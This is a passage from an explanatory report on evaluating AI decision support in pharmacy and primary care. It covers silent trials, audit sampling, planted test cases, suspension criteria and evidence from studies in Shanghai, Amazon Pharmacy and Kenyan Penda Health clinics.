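*STEP* (2026) describes a silent trial as running an unchanging version of the AI on live data while hiding its predictions from clinicians. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows why good results on past data aren't enough. The model it studied used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. In the original tests its AUROC was 0.90, meaning it had a 90% chance of scoring a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery above a randomly chosen one that didn't. An AUROC of 0.50 is no better than chance.

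In a silent trial on 523 kidneys, the model classed every kidney as needing surgery, and its AUROC was 0.50. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images raised the AUROC to 0.84. The researchers had first suspected that the new patients were too different from the old ones, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected barely helped. A retrained version reached 0.92 on another 711 kidneys. A discrepancy system could be disrupted in the same way, without producing an error message, if a drug database replaced its severity labels with numbers.

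Silent running also shows how much work the system will create. *Design and implementation of a clinical decision support tool* reports that an American team ran a palliative care tool for emergency departments silently for four weeks. Its alerts fired 844 times in about 9,000 visits. A hospital could count discrepancy flags the same way and check that it has enough reviewers before anyone relies on the flags.

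Someone still has to check whether the output of a silent trial is right. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures, but far fewer checked the output against what was clinically true in that setting. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), a test at Singapore General Hospital, nurses and junior doctors finalised their decisions before consulting the chatbot, then recorded whether its answer matched the senior doctor's advice. This kept the chatbot from influencing their decisions, but a blinded assessor would have judged the match more neutrally.

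A silent trial can't show whether the system improves care, because nobody acts on the output. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) makes this point and calls for a separate comparison to measure the benefits and the unnecessary reviews.

That comparison can start during the limited release. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without an AI tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that the tool also ran in the background for clinicians without access, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. Observers who followed clinicians at work found that slow computer systems delayed the AI's feedback, a problem that earlier testing had missed.

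A hospital could begin with anticoagulants and show the AI's proposals to half of its reviewers. Antidotes should come later, because a wrong answer could harm a patient within minutes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends deciding in advance on the criteria for stopping such a rollout.

### Measuring the AI, the reviewer and the two together

The screen design that records a reviewer's judgement before showing the proposal also provides the data for three separate measures.

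| What to measure | Answer to compare with the reference | What to do if the result is poor |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | The proposal, stored before the reviewer starts | Correct the data or the model, or switch proposals off |
| The reviewer alone | The first judgement, made before seeing the proposal | Provide more time, training or evidence |
| The two together | The final decision | Check which right answers the reviewer abandoned |

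If reviewers' final decisions are less accurate than their first judgements, the AI's proposals are making their decisions worse, even if the AI scores well when tested alone. The team should also record the time per case and the harm that each wrong decision could do.

The reviewer's acceptance rate can't replace any of these measures. For example, two pharmacists might review the same 100 proposals, of which 80 are right. Anna accepts those 80 and corrects the other 20. Ben accepts 60 right proposals and all 20 wrong ones, and replaces the remaining 20 right ones with wrong answers. Both accept 80% of the proposals, but Anna ends up with the right answer in all 100 cases and Ben in 60.

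Acceptance may also depend on what the recipient would have to do. In *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*, doctors accepted 81.5% of the pharmacists' on-call recommendations to stop a drug, but only 52.1% of their routine recommendations to switch drugs. A count of changed prescriptions can also miss useful responses. In *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* (2026), Simona, Lourenço and colleagues found that doctors at Geneva's university hospitals often responded to heart rhythm warnings with extra monitoring.

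### Finding what the system missed

To find discrepancies that the software missed, an auditor compares the sources by hand in a random sample of unflagged cases.

Finding no errors in such a sample doesn't mean that there are none. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use the chance of drawing a clean sample to find the highest error rate, *p*, that is still compatible with *n* clean cases at 95% confidence:

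(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 cases, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. If the true rate were any higher, a sample of 300 would be clean less than 5% of the time. The "rule of three" divides 3 by the number of cases and gives nearly the same result, 3/300 = 1%.

To rule out a lower error rate *p* with 95% confidence, the auditor needs to review *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) cases and find no errors. The times below assume ten minutes per case.

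| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Auditor's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4,993 hours |

An error rate of 1% still means 1,000 missed discrepancies if the software leaves 100,000 comparisons unflagged. If the auditor finds one error among the 300 sampled cases, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6%. To bring it back to 1%, the auditor would then need a sample of 473 with no more than one error.

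The limit is also much higher for any small group within the sample. If 30 of the 300 cases involve antidotes and none has an error, the true error rate for antidotes could still be as high as 9.5%. A hospital that is concerned about antidote errors needs to sample more antidote cases.

The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If an auditor catches only 80% of errors and finds none in 300 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.2%. Comparing the sources by hand also won't expose an error that all of them share.

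The team can plant cases with known answers to test for problems too rare to appear in a sample. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, an alert to check thyroid function in patients taking the heart drug amiodarone stopped working after the drug's internal code changed in another system. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016) describes this case and notes that missing alerts are particularly hard to detect. If the hospital had tested the alert every night on an invented patient taking amiodarone, staff could have discovered the failure the next morning.

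Invented patients are also useful before launch. *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* describes an alert system for kidney transplant patients that its developers tested on both fictitious and real patients. The system's sensitivity was 76% at first because of software bugs and rose to 100% after the team fixed them. A developer should confirm such an improvement on new cases, because fixes made to pass one set of tests may not work on other cases.

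The team can also plant wrong proposals in the review queue to measure how often reviewers catch the AI's rare mistakes. The planted errors should resemble mistakes the system has made, because an absurd proposal is too easy to reject.

Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted cases, but not which cases are planted. The software must keep these cases out of patient records and prevent any decision on them from becoming local advice. A pharmacist who catches eight of ten planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, so the team should pool results across reviewers before drawing conclusions.

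### Signs of trouble

Most warning signs could have a harmless or a worrying cause, so the response should start with a check that can distinguish between them.

| Sign | Possible causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews become very short | Easier cases, or reviewers who no longer read the sources | Have a second reviewer repeat a sample; reduce the workload if quality has dropped |
| Acceptance approaches 100% | An accurate AI, or automatic approval | Plant wrong proposals and compare first judgements with final decisions |
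| The backlog grows | More flags, harder cases or too few staff | Move urgent cases to on-call staff and add reviewers or narrow the system's scope |
| Reviewers disagree more often | Unclear questions, new evidence or different training | Discuss the disputed cases together and rewrite the question or the guidance |
| Flags jump after an update | Real changes in advice, or a data fault | Hold the non-urgent flags, compare both versions on the test set, and restore the old one if the new one is faulty |
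| Flags suddenly stop | A quiet day, or a broken connection | Run the planted cases and tell staff if checking is unavailable |

A backlog soon delays new cases. If 30 cases arrive each working day and reviewers close 25, 100 cases will be waiting after 20 working days. A new case at the back of the queue then waits four working days, which is too long for a patient already taking a risky combination of drugs.

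The team needs to know the normal number of flags to recognise a jump. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* describes a vaccination alert whose developers logged its daily volume and examined the detailed records whenever the volume departed from its usual pattern. A discrepancy system should also log every change to a database, prompt or model, so that the team can match a jump to its cause.

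Even a change meant only to save computer memory needs testing. When Saukkoriipi and colleagues stored Llama-3.1-70B in a compressed 8-bit format, its accuracy dropped from 95.3% to 65.1%. In a 4-bit format, which uses less memory than 8-bit, its accuracy was 92.1%.

### When to suspend the system

The oversight committee should write down the conditions for suspension before launch, while nobody is under pressure to keep the system running. Reasonable conditions include:

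- The system contributed to serious harm, or staff caught an error just before it could cause such harm.
- The software misses a planted case that it previously detected, and the team can't explain why.
- Somebody changed the model, the prompt or a data source without rerunning the test set.
- Urgent cases regularly pass their deadline without a decision.
- The rate of harmful errors in audits exceeds the limit that the committee set.

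If the proposals are bad but the flags are reliable, the hospital can switch off only the proposals and let pharmacists keep reviewing discrepancies. If the hospital stops the checking because the software misses discrepancies, staff need to know that it has stopped. Before restarting the system, the team should find the cause, rerun the test set and run the corrected version silently.

The audit limit should be consistent with the error rate the committee accepts. If the committee accepts a rate of 0.5% but suspends the system after any error in a sample of 300, it has a 78% chance of suspending a system that just meets its standard. A single minor error should therefore lead to a larger sample, though a single dangerous one may justify immediate suspension. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found limited direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire AI models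 in routine practice, so there is little experience to guide these choices.

### Retraining on decisions that the AI influenced

A log of adjudications records an expert's answer and reason for each case, but some of those answers came from the AI, which makes the log less reliable as training data than it appears. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 proposals and 100 are wrong. Reviewers correct 40 of the wrong proposals and accept the other 60, along with all 900 correct ones. Judged by the log, the AI was right 96% of the time, although the true figure is 90%.

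If the team trains a new version on that log, it trains the system to repeat the 60 errors. If the team also tests the new version on the log, the test will score those repeated errors as correct. Reviewers may then see the same wrong answer more often and find it more convincing because colleagues appear to have confirmed it.

Reviewers' first judgements, recorded before the AI's proposal appeared, are safer to learn from. They aren't completely independent of the AI, since a pharmacist may have read local advice that an earlier proposal shaped. The team should therefore record which decisions the AI could have influenced and keep a separate test set judged by experts who never saw its answers. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* likewise recommends that developers either show that a model didn't influence the care used to judge it or keep a comparison group that doesn't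 see its signals. Reviewers who work without proposals during the limited release can provide that group.

Another gap in the log is that it contains only cases the software flagged. A model trained on it may learn to raise fewer false flags, but it gets no examples of discrepancies the software missed. The auditor's random samples can supply some, as long as the team doesn't use the same cases for both training and testing. Before the retrained model replaces the old one, the team has to repeat the evaluation on the test set and the silent running.

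## Whether AI-supported review makes care safer

An AI can do well on a test set, and pharmacists can work well with it, without reducing harm to patients. A hospital therefore has to measure patient outcomes to find out whether care is safer. When deciding whether to use the AI, it should compare pharmacists who have it with pharmacists who don't. To find out whether pharmacists still add anything, it should compare pharmacists using the AI with the AI alone.

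Researchers have made these comparisons in prescription review, pharmacy data entry and primary care. None of the studies asked reviewers to resolve a contradiction between two drug references, so how far each result applies depends on how similar its task is to that one.

### Pharmacists with and without AI

In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested six hospital pharmacists in Singapore on 40 invented patients. The cases contained 91 prescribing errors adapted from the hospital's records, and an expert panel judged that 29 of them could cause serious harm. Each pharmacist reviewed seven or eight cases with the AI's report attached and a different seven or eight without it. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the problem and recommended an acceptable action.

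The pharmacists identified 61% of the errors with the AI and 46% without it. But the differences between pharmacists alone, the AI alone and pharmacists with the AI were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so chance could easily explain the gap. Six people produced at most 48 case reviews in each mode, and their scores varied widely.

The results also differed by type of error. Pharmacists with the AI scored 66% on the serious errors, about one and a half times their score without it, but on dosing errors the AI lowered their score from 52% to 43%. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing practice varies between regions and institutions, and that the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was trained on general text that might not match local guidance. A review system could have the same problem, because its model may already have learned one side of a discrepancy in training.

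Giving the model the hospital's own drug monographs and protocols didn't improve its accuracy without a pharmacist, which was 49% with the documents and 51% without them. Ong and colleagues suggest that a model's output may follow its training when retrieved text conflicts with it. They didn't test that explanation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, but a developer whose system compares conflicting texts should check for this problem.

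A later paper, *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), overstates these results by citing Ong's study as showing significantly better detection than either method alone. It also incorrectly describes the reviewers as physicians and the model as GPT-4.

Their own results are much stronger. Two junior pharmacists at a Shanghai teaching hospital, with one or two years' experience, reviewed 213 real outpatient prescriptions from late 2025. Qwen3-14B, a small open model running on the hospital's own server, checked each prescription against the package inserts (the Chinese product labels) for its drugs. One pharmacist reviewed each prescription alone and the other reviewed it with the AI's alerts. They swapped roles halfway through, after a two-week break. Two supervising pharmacists, who didn't see any of the results,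 judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate. A senior colleague settled their disagreements.

| | Pharmacist alone | AI alone | Pharmacist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate prescriptions found (of 62) | 34 | 62 | 61 |
| Sound prescriptions wrongly flagged (of 151) | 9 | 15 | 5 |
| Sensitivity | 55% | 100% | 98% |
| Specificity | 94.0% | 90.1% | 96.7% |
| Accuracy | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.2% |

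The AI also cut the average review time from 2.3 minutes to 1.1. The second figure excludes the 15 to 30 seconds the model took to process each prescription beforehand.

The improvement over pharmacists working alone is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but it may be smaller at other hospitals. These pharmacists missed nearly half the problems on their own, and more experienced pharmacists would have less room to improve.

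The study is also less relevant to discrepancy review than it looks. The 62 prescriptions contained 67 errors: 51 drugs that didn't fit the recorded diagnosis, 11 wrong doses and five duplicated treatments. None was a clinically significant drug interaction or a confirmed contraindication, so the study can't show how the AI would handle a drug pair such as dabigatran and atorvastatin.

The model also did poorly on drug interactions. Without the package inserts, it invented interactions for 16 prescriptions. With them, it still made false statements about ten prescriptions, and eight of those concerned interactions.

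The AI had only one kind of source to follow, the package insert. Liu and colleagues chose inserts because they are the legally binding reference in China and because subscription databases such as Micromedex need a licence and an outside connection. Because the hospital had chosen one authority, its reviewers did not have to resolve conflicts between references, which made their job easier than that of a pharmacist who has to decide between Micromedex and Lexicomp.

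### What the pharmacist adds to the AI

With the AI's alerts, the pharmacists in Shanghai were right on 207 prescriptions, compared with 198 for the AI alone. They overruled the AI on 11 prescriptions, dismissing ten of its 15 false alarms and one correct alert. Liu and colleagues don't report a significance test for this comparison, but one can be calculated from the published counts. If the pharmacists' changes had been equally likely to be right or wrong, a split at least as uneven as ten to one would occur about 1% of the time.

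Accuracy gives false alarms and missed problems equal weight. Here the pharmacists prevented ten false alarms and let one inappropriate prescription through. If a missed problem is more than ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the AI alone did better on this sample, even without counting the pharmacists' time.

Some of the false alarms may have been correct. The expert panel later re-examined prescriptions that it had judged appropriate but a pharmacist or the AI had flagged. This time it knew the results, and it decided that three of the prescriptions were inappropriate. All three must be among the five false alarms that the pharmacists accepted, because the pharmacists had identified them and had raised no false alarms of their own. By the panel's revised judgment, the pharmacists wrongly accepted only two alerts.

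The more serious limit is that the AI missed nothing, so the pharmacists had no chance to catch an omission. They accepted 66 of its 77 alerts and flagged none of the 136 prescriptions it had passed. They were right not to flag any of the 136, but a pharmacist who hadn't read them would have got the same result. Liu and colleagues recognise the danger that pharmacists could overlook errors the AI misses, and recommend regular audits of unflagged prescriptions.

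In Ong's study, the AI missed about half the errors, leaving many for the pharmacists to find. The AI alone found 52% of the serious errors, while pharmacists who had its report found 66%. But this difference is as uncertain as the study's other results.

Research from other fields gives less reason to expect a person to improve on a good AI. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The pairs tended to outperform the better partner when that partner was the person, but to do worse when it was the AI. In the chest X-ray study by Sun and colleagues, radiologists who always had AI help were barely more accurate than the AI alone.

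The Shanghai result goes against that average, because the AI performed better than the pharmacists and they still improved on its results. One likely reason is that all the AI's errors on this sample were false alarms. Each alert came with the relevant text from the package insert, so a pharmacist could check it in a minute or so. A missed problem produces no alert to check, so the same pharmacists might improve much less on an AI that raised fewer false alarms but missed more problems.

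This suggests that a pharmacist using a discrepancy system will be better at rejecting a bad flag than at noticing a missing one. Judging a proposed resolution is harder than either. Before rejecting a resolution such as "avoid this combination", the pharmacist may have to read several studies, and may still not know whether it is right.

### Near misses at Amazon Pharmacy

At Amazon Pharmacy, technicians retype each doctor's directions in a standard form, and a pharmacist checks the result. A small error can be fatal, such as typing "once daily" instead of "once weekly" for methotrexate capsules. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system that suggests the wording and warns the technician if the typed directions differ from the doctor's.

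The warning works much like a check for record discrepancies. MEDIC splits the doctor's and technician's versions into parts, such as dose, route and frequency, and compares them one by one. In a test on 795 past errors, it flagged 95.1%. Pais and colleagues say that it performed differently in live use but give no figure. The task is easier than settling a reference discrepancy, because the doctor's version is the standard and the technician only has to match it.

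When Amazon replaced its older software with MEDIC, near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). A near miss here is an error that the pharmacist catches and sends back. The study compared one period with another, so other changes at the pharmacy could have contributed. It also compared MEDIC with an earlier algorithm, so it can't show how much either improves on technicians working without one.

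Near misses are hard to interpret as a measure of safety because the count depends on both how many errors technicians make and how many of them pharmacists catch. Suppose technicians make 1,000 errors and pharmacists catch 900, leaving 100 uncaught. Near misses would fall by a third, to 600, if technicians made a third fewer errors and pharmacists still caught 90% of them, which would leave about 67 uncaught. They would also fall to 600 if technicians still made 1,000 errors but pharmacists caught only 600, which would leave 400 uncaught.

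| | Before | Technicians make fewer errors | Pharmacists catch fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 1,000 | 667 | 1,000 |
| Near misses | 900 | 600 | 600 |
| Errors that reach patients | 100 | 67 | 400 |

Nothing in the study suggests that Amazon's pharmacists became less careful, but technicians accepted the suggestions more often than before and edited the accepted ones less. This could mean that the suggestions were better or that staff checked them less. Pais and colleagues didn't measure errors that reached patients. A hospital that counts corrected discrepancies as a sign of safety would also need audits or planted errors to tell better suggestions from less careful checking.

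### Errors and outcomes in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence on patients comes from Penda Health's clinics, where most of the clinicians are clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the notes as the clinician types. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The tool supports the clinician, who still makes every decision. It reviews whole visits, mostly for infections and other common illnesses, and doesn't compare information sources.

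*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* covered 39,849 visits in early 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the AI tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

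Part of that improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better treatment, because the raters saw only what clinicians had written. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for those without it. Pairs of raters also agreed only modestly on which visits contained a treatment error (kappa 0.22). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

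Patients reported little difference. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said that they weren't feeling better, a gap that chance could explain (p = 0.23). Penda got no answer from about 60% of patients. The median visit also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

A larger effect on errors than on health is to be expected. The raters found fault with about half the treatments, yet more than 95% of the patients who answered the call felt better, probably because most of their illnesses would have passed anyway. Whether patients seek care elsewhere is also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Patients who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to do so than those who had received only appropriate drugs (7.9% versus 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

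*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial whose main outcome was patients' health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

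The raw percentages slightly favour the group without AI, but the adjusted result favours the group with it, probably because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. In the adjusted analysis, the effect of the tool ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

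Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visit notes and again preferred those written with the tool. The odds that they rated the diagnosis or treatment plan as appropriate were about 1.7 times as high for these notes as for those written without it. Yet most measures of what clinicians did showed no clear change, including correct antibiotic use in patients with fever and treatment of newly diagnosed high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents the model cost to run. The researchers chose this spending analysis after the trial, so the result needs confirming.

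The effect may have been small partly because clinicians often didn't do what the tool advised. An expert panel examined 1,000 of its red alerts and judged 918 to be safe and appropriate, and 42 to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The panel thought the clinician's decision was justified in only 284 cases.

In these clinics, clinicians failing to fully carry out sound advice was a more common problem than clinicians accepting bad advice, which is what experiments on automation bias show. Coaching may help. During the first study, Penda sent clinicians their own figures and had respected colleagues explain the tool. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell from 35–40% to 20%. The later trial added no such incentives or enforcement.

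The average result can also miss rare but important benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits the tool with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in a baby. She says she would otherwise have sent the child home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A 14-day count of treatment failures might not capture such a benefit, because a child with an undetected defect may seem no worse two weeks later. But one success can't show how often the tool helps or misleads.

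### Why harm is so hard to measure

Agweyu and colleagues describe the tool as safe, as does the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

The trial found no serious harm from the tool among 4,693 patients, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3/4,693, or 0.06%. At Penda, which has about 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean about 250 serious harms a year.

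Showing a benefit takes even more patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harm from *p*₁ to *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many patients:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

In the Kenyan trial, 0.3% of patients in the AI group died or went to hospital, compared with 0.4% in the group without AI. If that difference is real, confirming it would take about 109,000 patients, half in each group. The researchers also estimated from simulations that they would need more than 100,000, and they decided not to extend the trial.

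A hospital that reviews drug discrepancies would find this harder still, because each decision affects only the patients who take that pair of drugs. It could pool its results with other hospitals or measure a more common outcome. Suppose 5% of patients on anticoagulants have a bleed that needs treatment, and better advice would lower that to 4%. A trial would then need about 6,700 patients per group, which several large hospitals could recruit together.

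Until someone runs such a trial, hospitals have to rely on intermediate measures, such as how many dangerous drug combinations doctors prescribe. These are worth collecting, but the Kenyan results suggest that patients' health may not improve as much as these measures do.

### The case for letting the AI decide

If an AI does as well alone as it does with a pharmacist, the pharmacist's review adds cost and delay without benefit. In Shanghai, the pharmacist working with the AI missed only one problem, which the AI had flagged and the pharmacist had dismissed. In Kenya, experts approved of most red alerts, but clinicians fully followed only a fifth of them. Anyone who puts patients ahead of professional roles could reasonably ask why a person should make the final decision.

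In two deaths during the first Penda study, of a young adult with chest pain and a baby with low oxygen, the software had generated red alerts that called for closer examination. The young adult's clinician was in the group without the tool, so the alerts stayed hidden. The baby's clinician had the tool, but its red alerts didn't appear reliably at that stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

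The argument is strongest where there is no pharmacist to do the review. Ong and colleagues suggest that an autonomous or partly autonomous system could fill gaps in understaffed places. The fair comparison there is between the AI and no review at all, so an AI that makes some mistakes could still prevent more harm than it causes.

Supporters of human review can reply that most of this evidence concerns flags, and a flag has much less effect than a decision. In Shanghai, a false alarm took up about a minute of a pharmacist's time. If the software had acted on every alert automatically, it would have blocked or changed 15 of 151 sound prescriptions. Errors would also be rarer in many other clinics. Liu and colleagues estimate that if only 5% of prescriptions had a problem, 35% of the AI's alerts would be right. If the software acted on all of those alerts, nearly two-thirds of its changes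 would be mistakes.

The deaths in Kenya aren't evidence for automatic decisions either. Software can't examine a patient's chest or give a baby oxygen, so someone had to see the alert and act on it. A louder alarm or a call to a second clinician would have addressed that failure better than giving the AI more authority.

An autonomous system also has to detect when it shouldn't answer. Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with a model trained on 1.5 million examples. MEDIC stopped when its safety rules found a conflict or a missing detail, while the other model answered every time, with misleadingly high confidence. On the roughly 80% of prescriptions for which MEDIC made a suggestion, the other model's suggestions would have caused about 40% fewer near misses. But across all the prescriptions, they would have caused about 50% more than MEDIC's. MEDIC's overall advantage depended on a technician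 handling the prescriptions it declined.

A wrong resolution of a reference discrepancy becomes local advice and affects every later patient on those drugs, so a hospital needs evidence on the AI's resolutions before it lets them take effect. The antidote study doesn't provide that evidence, because no expert checked the models' answers. A human adjudicator's mistake spreads in the same way, so this risk alone doesn't prove that a person should decide.

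With that evidence, a hospital could work out whether review is worthwhile. Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils. Review improves accuracy only if:

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*s*

The pharmacists in Shanghai corrected ten of the AI's 15 wrong answers and changed one of its 198 right answers to a wrong one. At those rates, review would improve accuracy as long as the AI was wrong in more than about 0.75% of cases, and this AI was wrong in 7%. But the rate at which the pharmacists changed right answers to wrong ones is uncertain, because it is based on a single case. The true rate could be as high as 2.8%, which would raise the break-even point to about 4%. Review might then reduce accuracy if the AI was wrong in only 2% of cases.

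That calculation holds only if reviewers stay equally alert as errors become rarer, which is unlikely. It also counts all errors equally, so a team should calculate separately for each kind of discrepancy and for errors that could cause serious harm. For antidotes, preventing one dangerous mistake could justify many reviews that change nothing.

The hospital also has an option between routine approval and full autonomy. In some breast screening, a radiologist reads the scan first, and the AI prompts a second look only if it disagrees. A pharmacist could likewise settle a discrepancy without seeing the AI's stored proposal, and the software could return the case only if the two answers differed. The AI could then flag a possible mistake but couldn't carry out its own answer. This approach would save less time than automatic resolution, and it wouldn't catch a mistake that the pharmacist and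 the AI both made.
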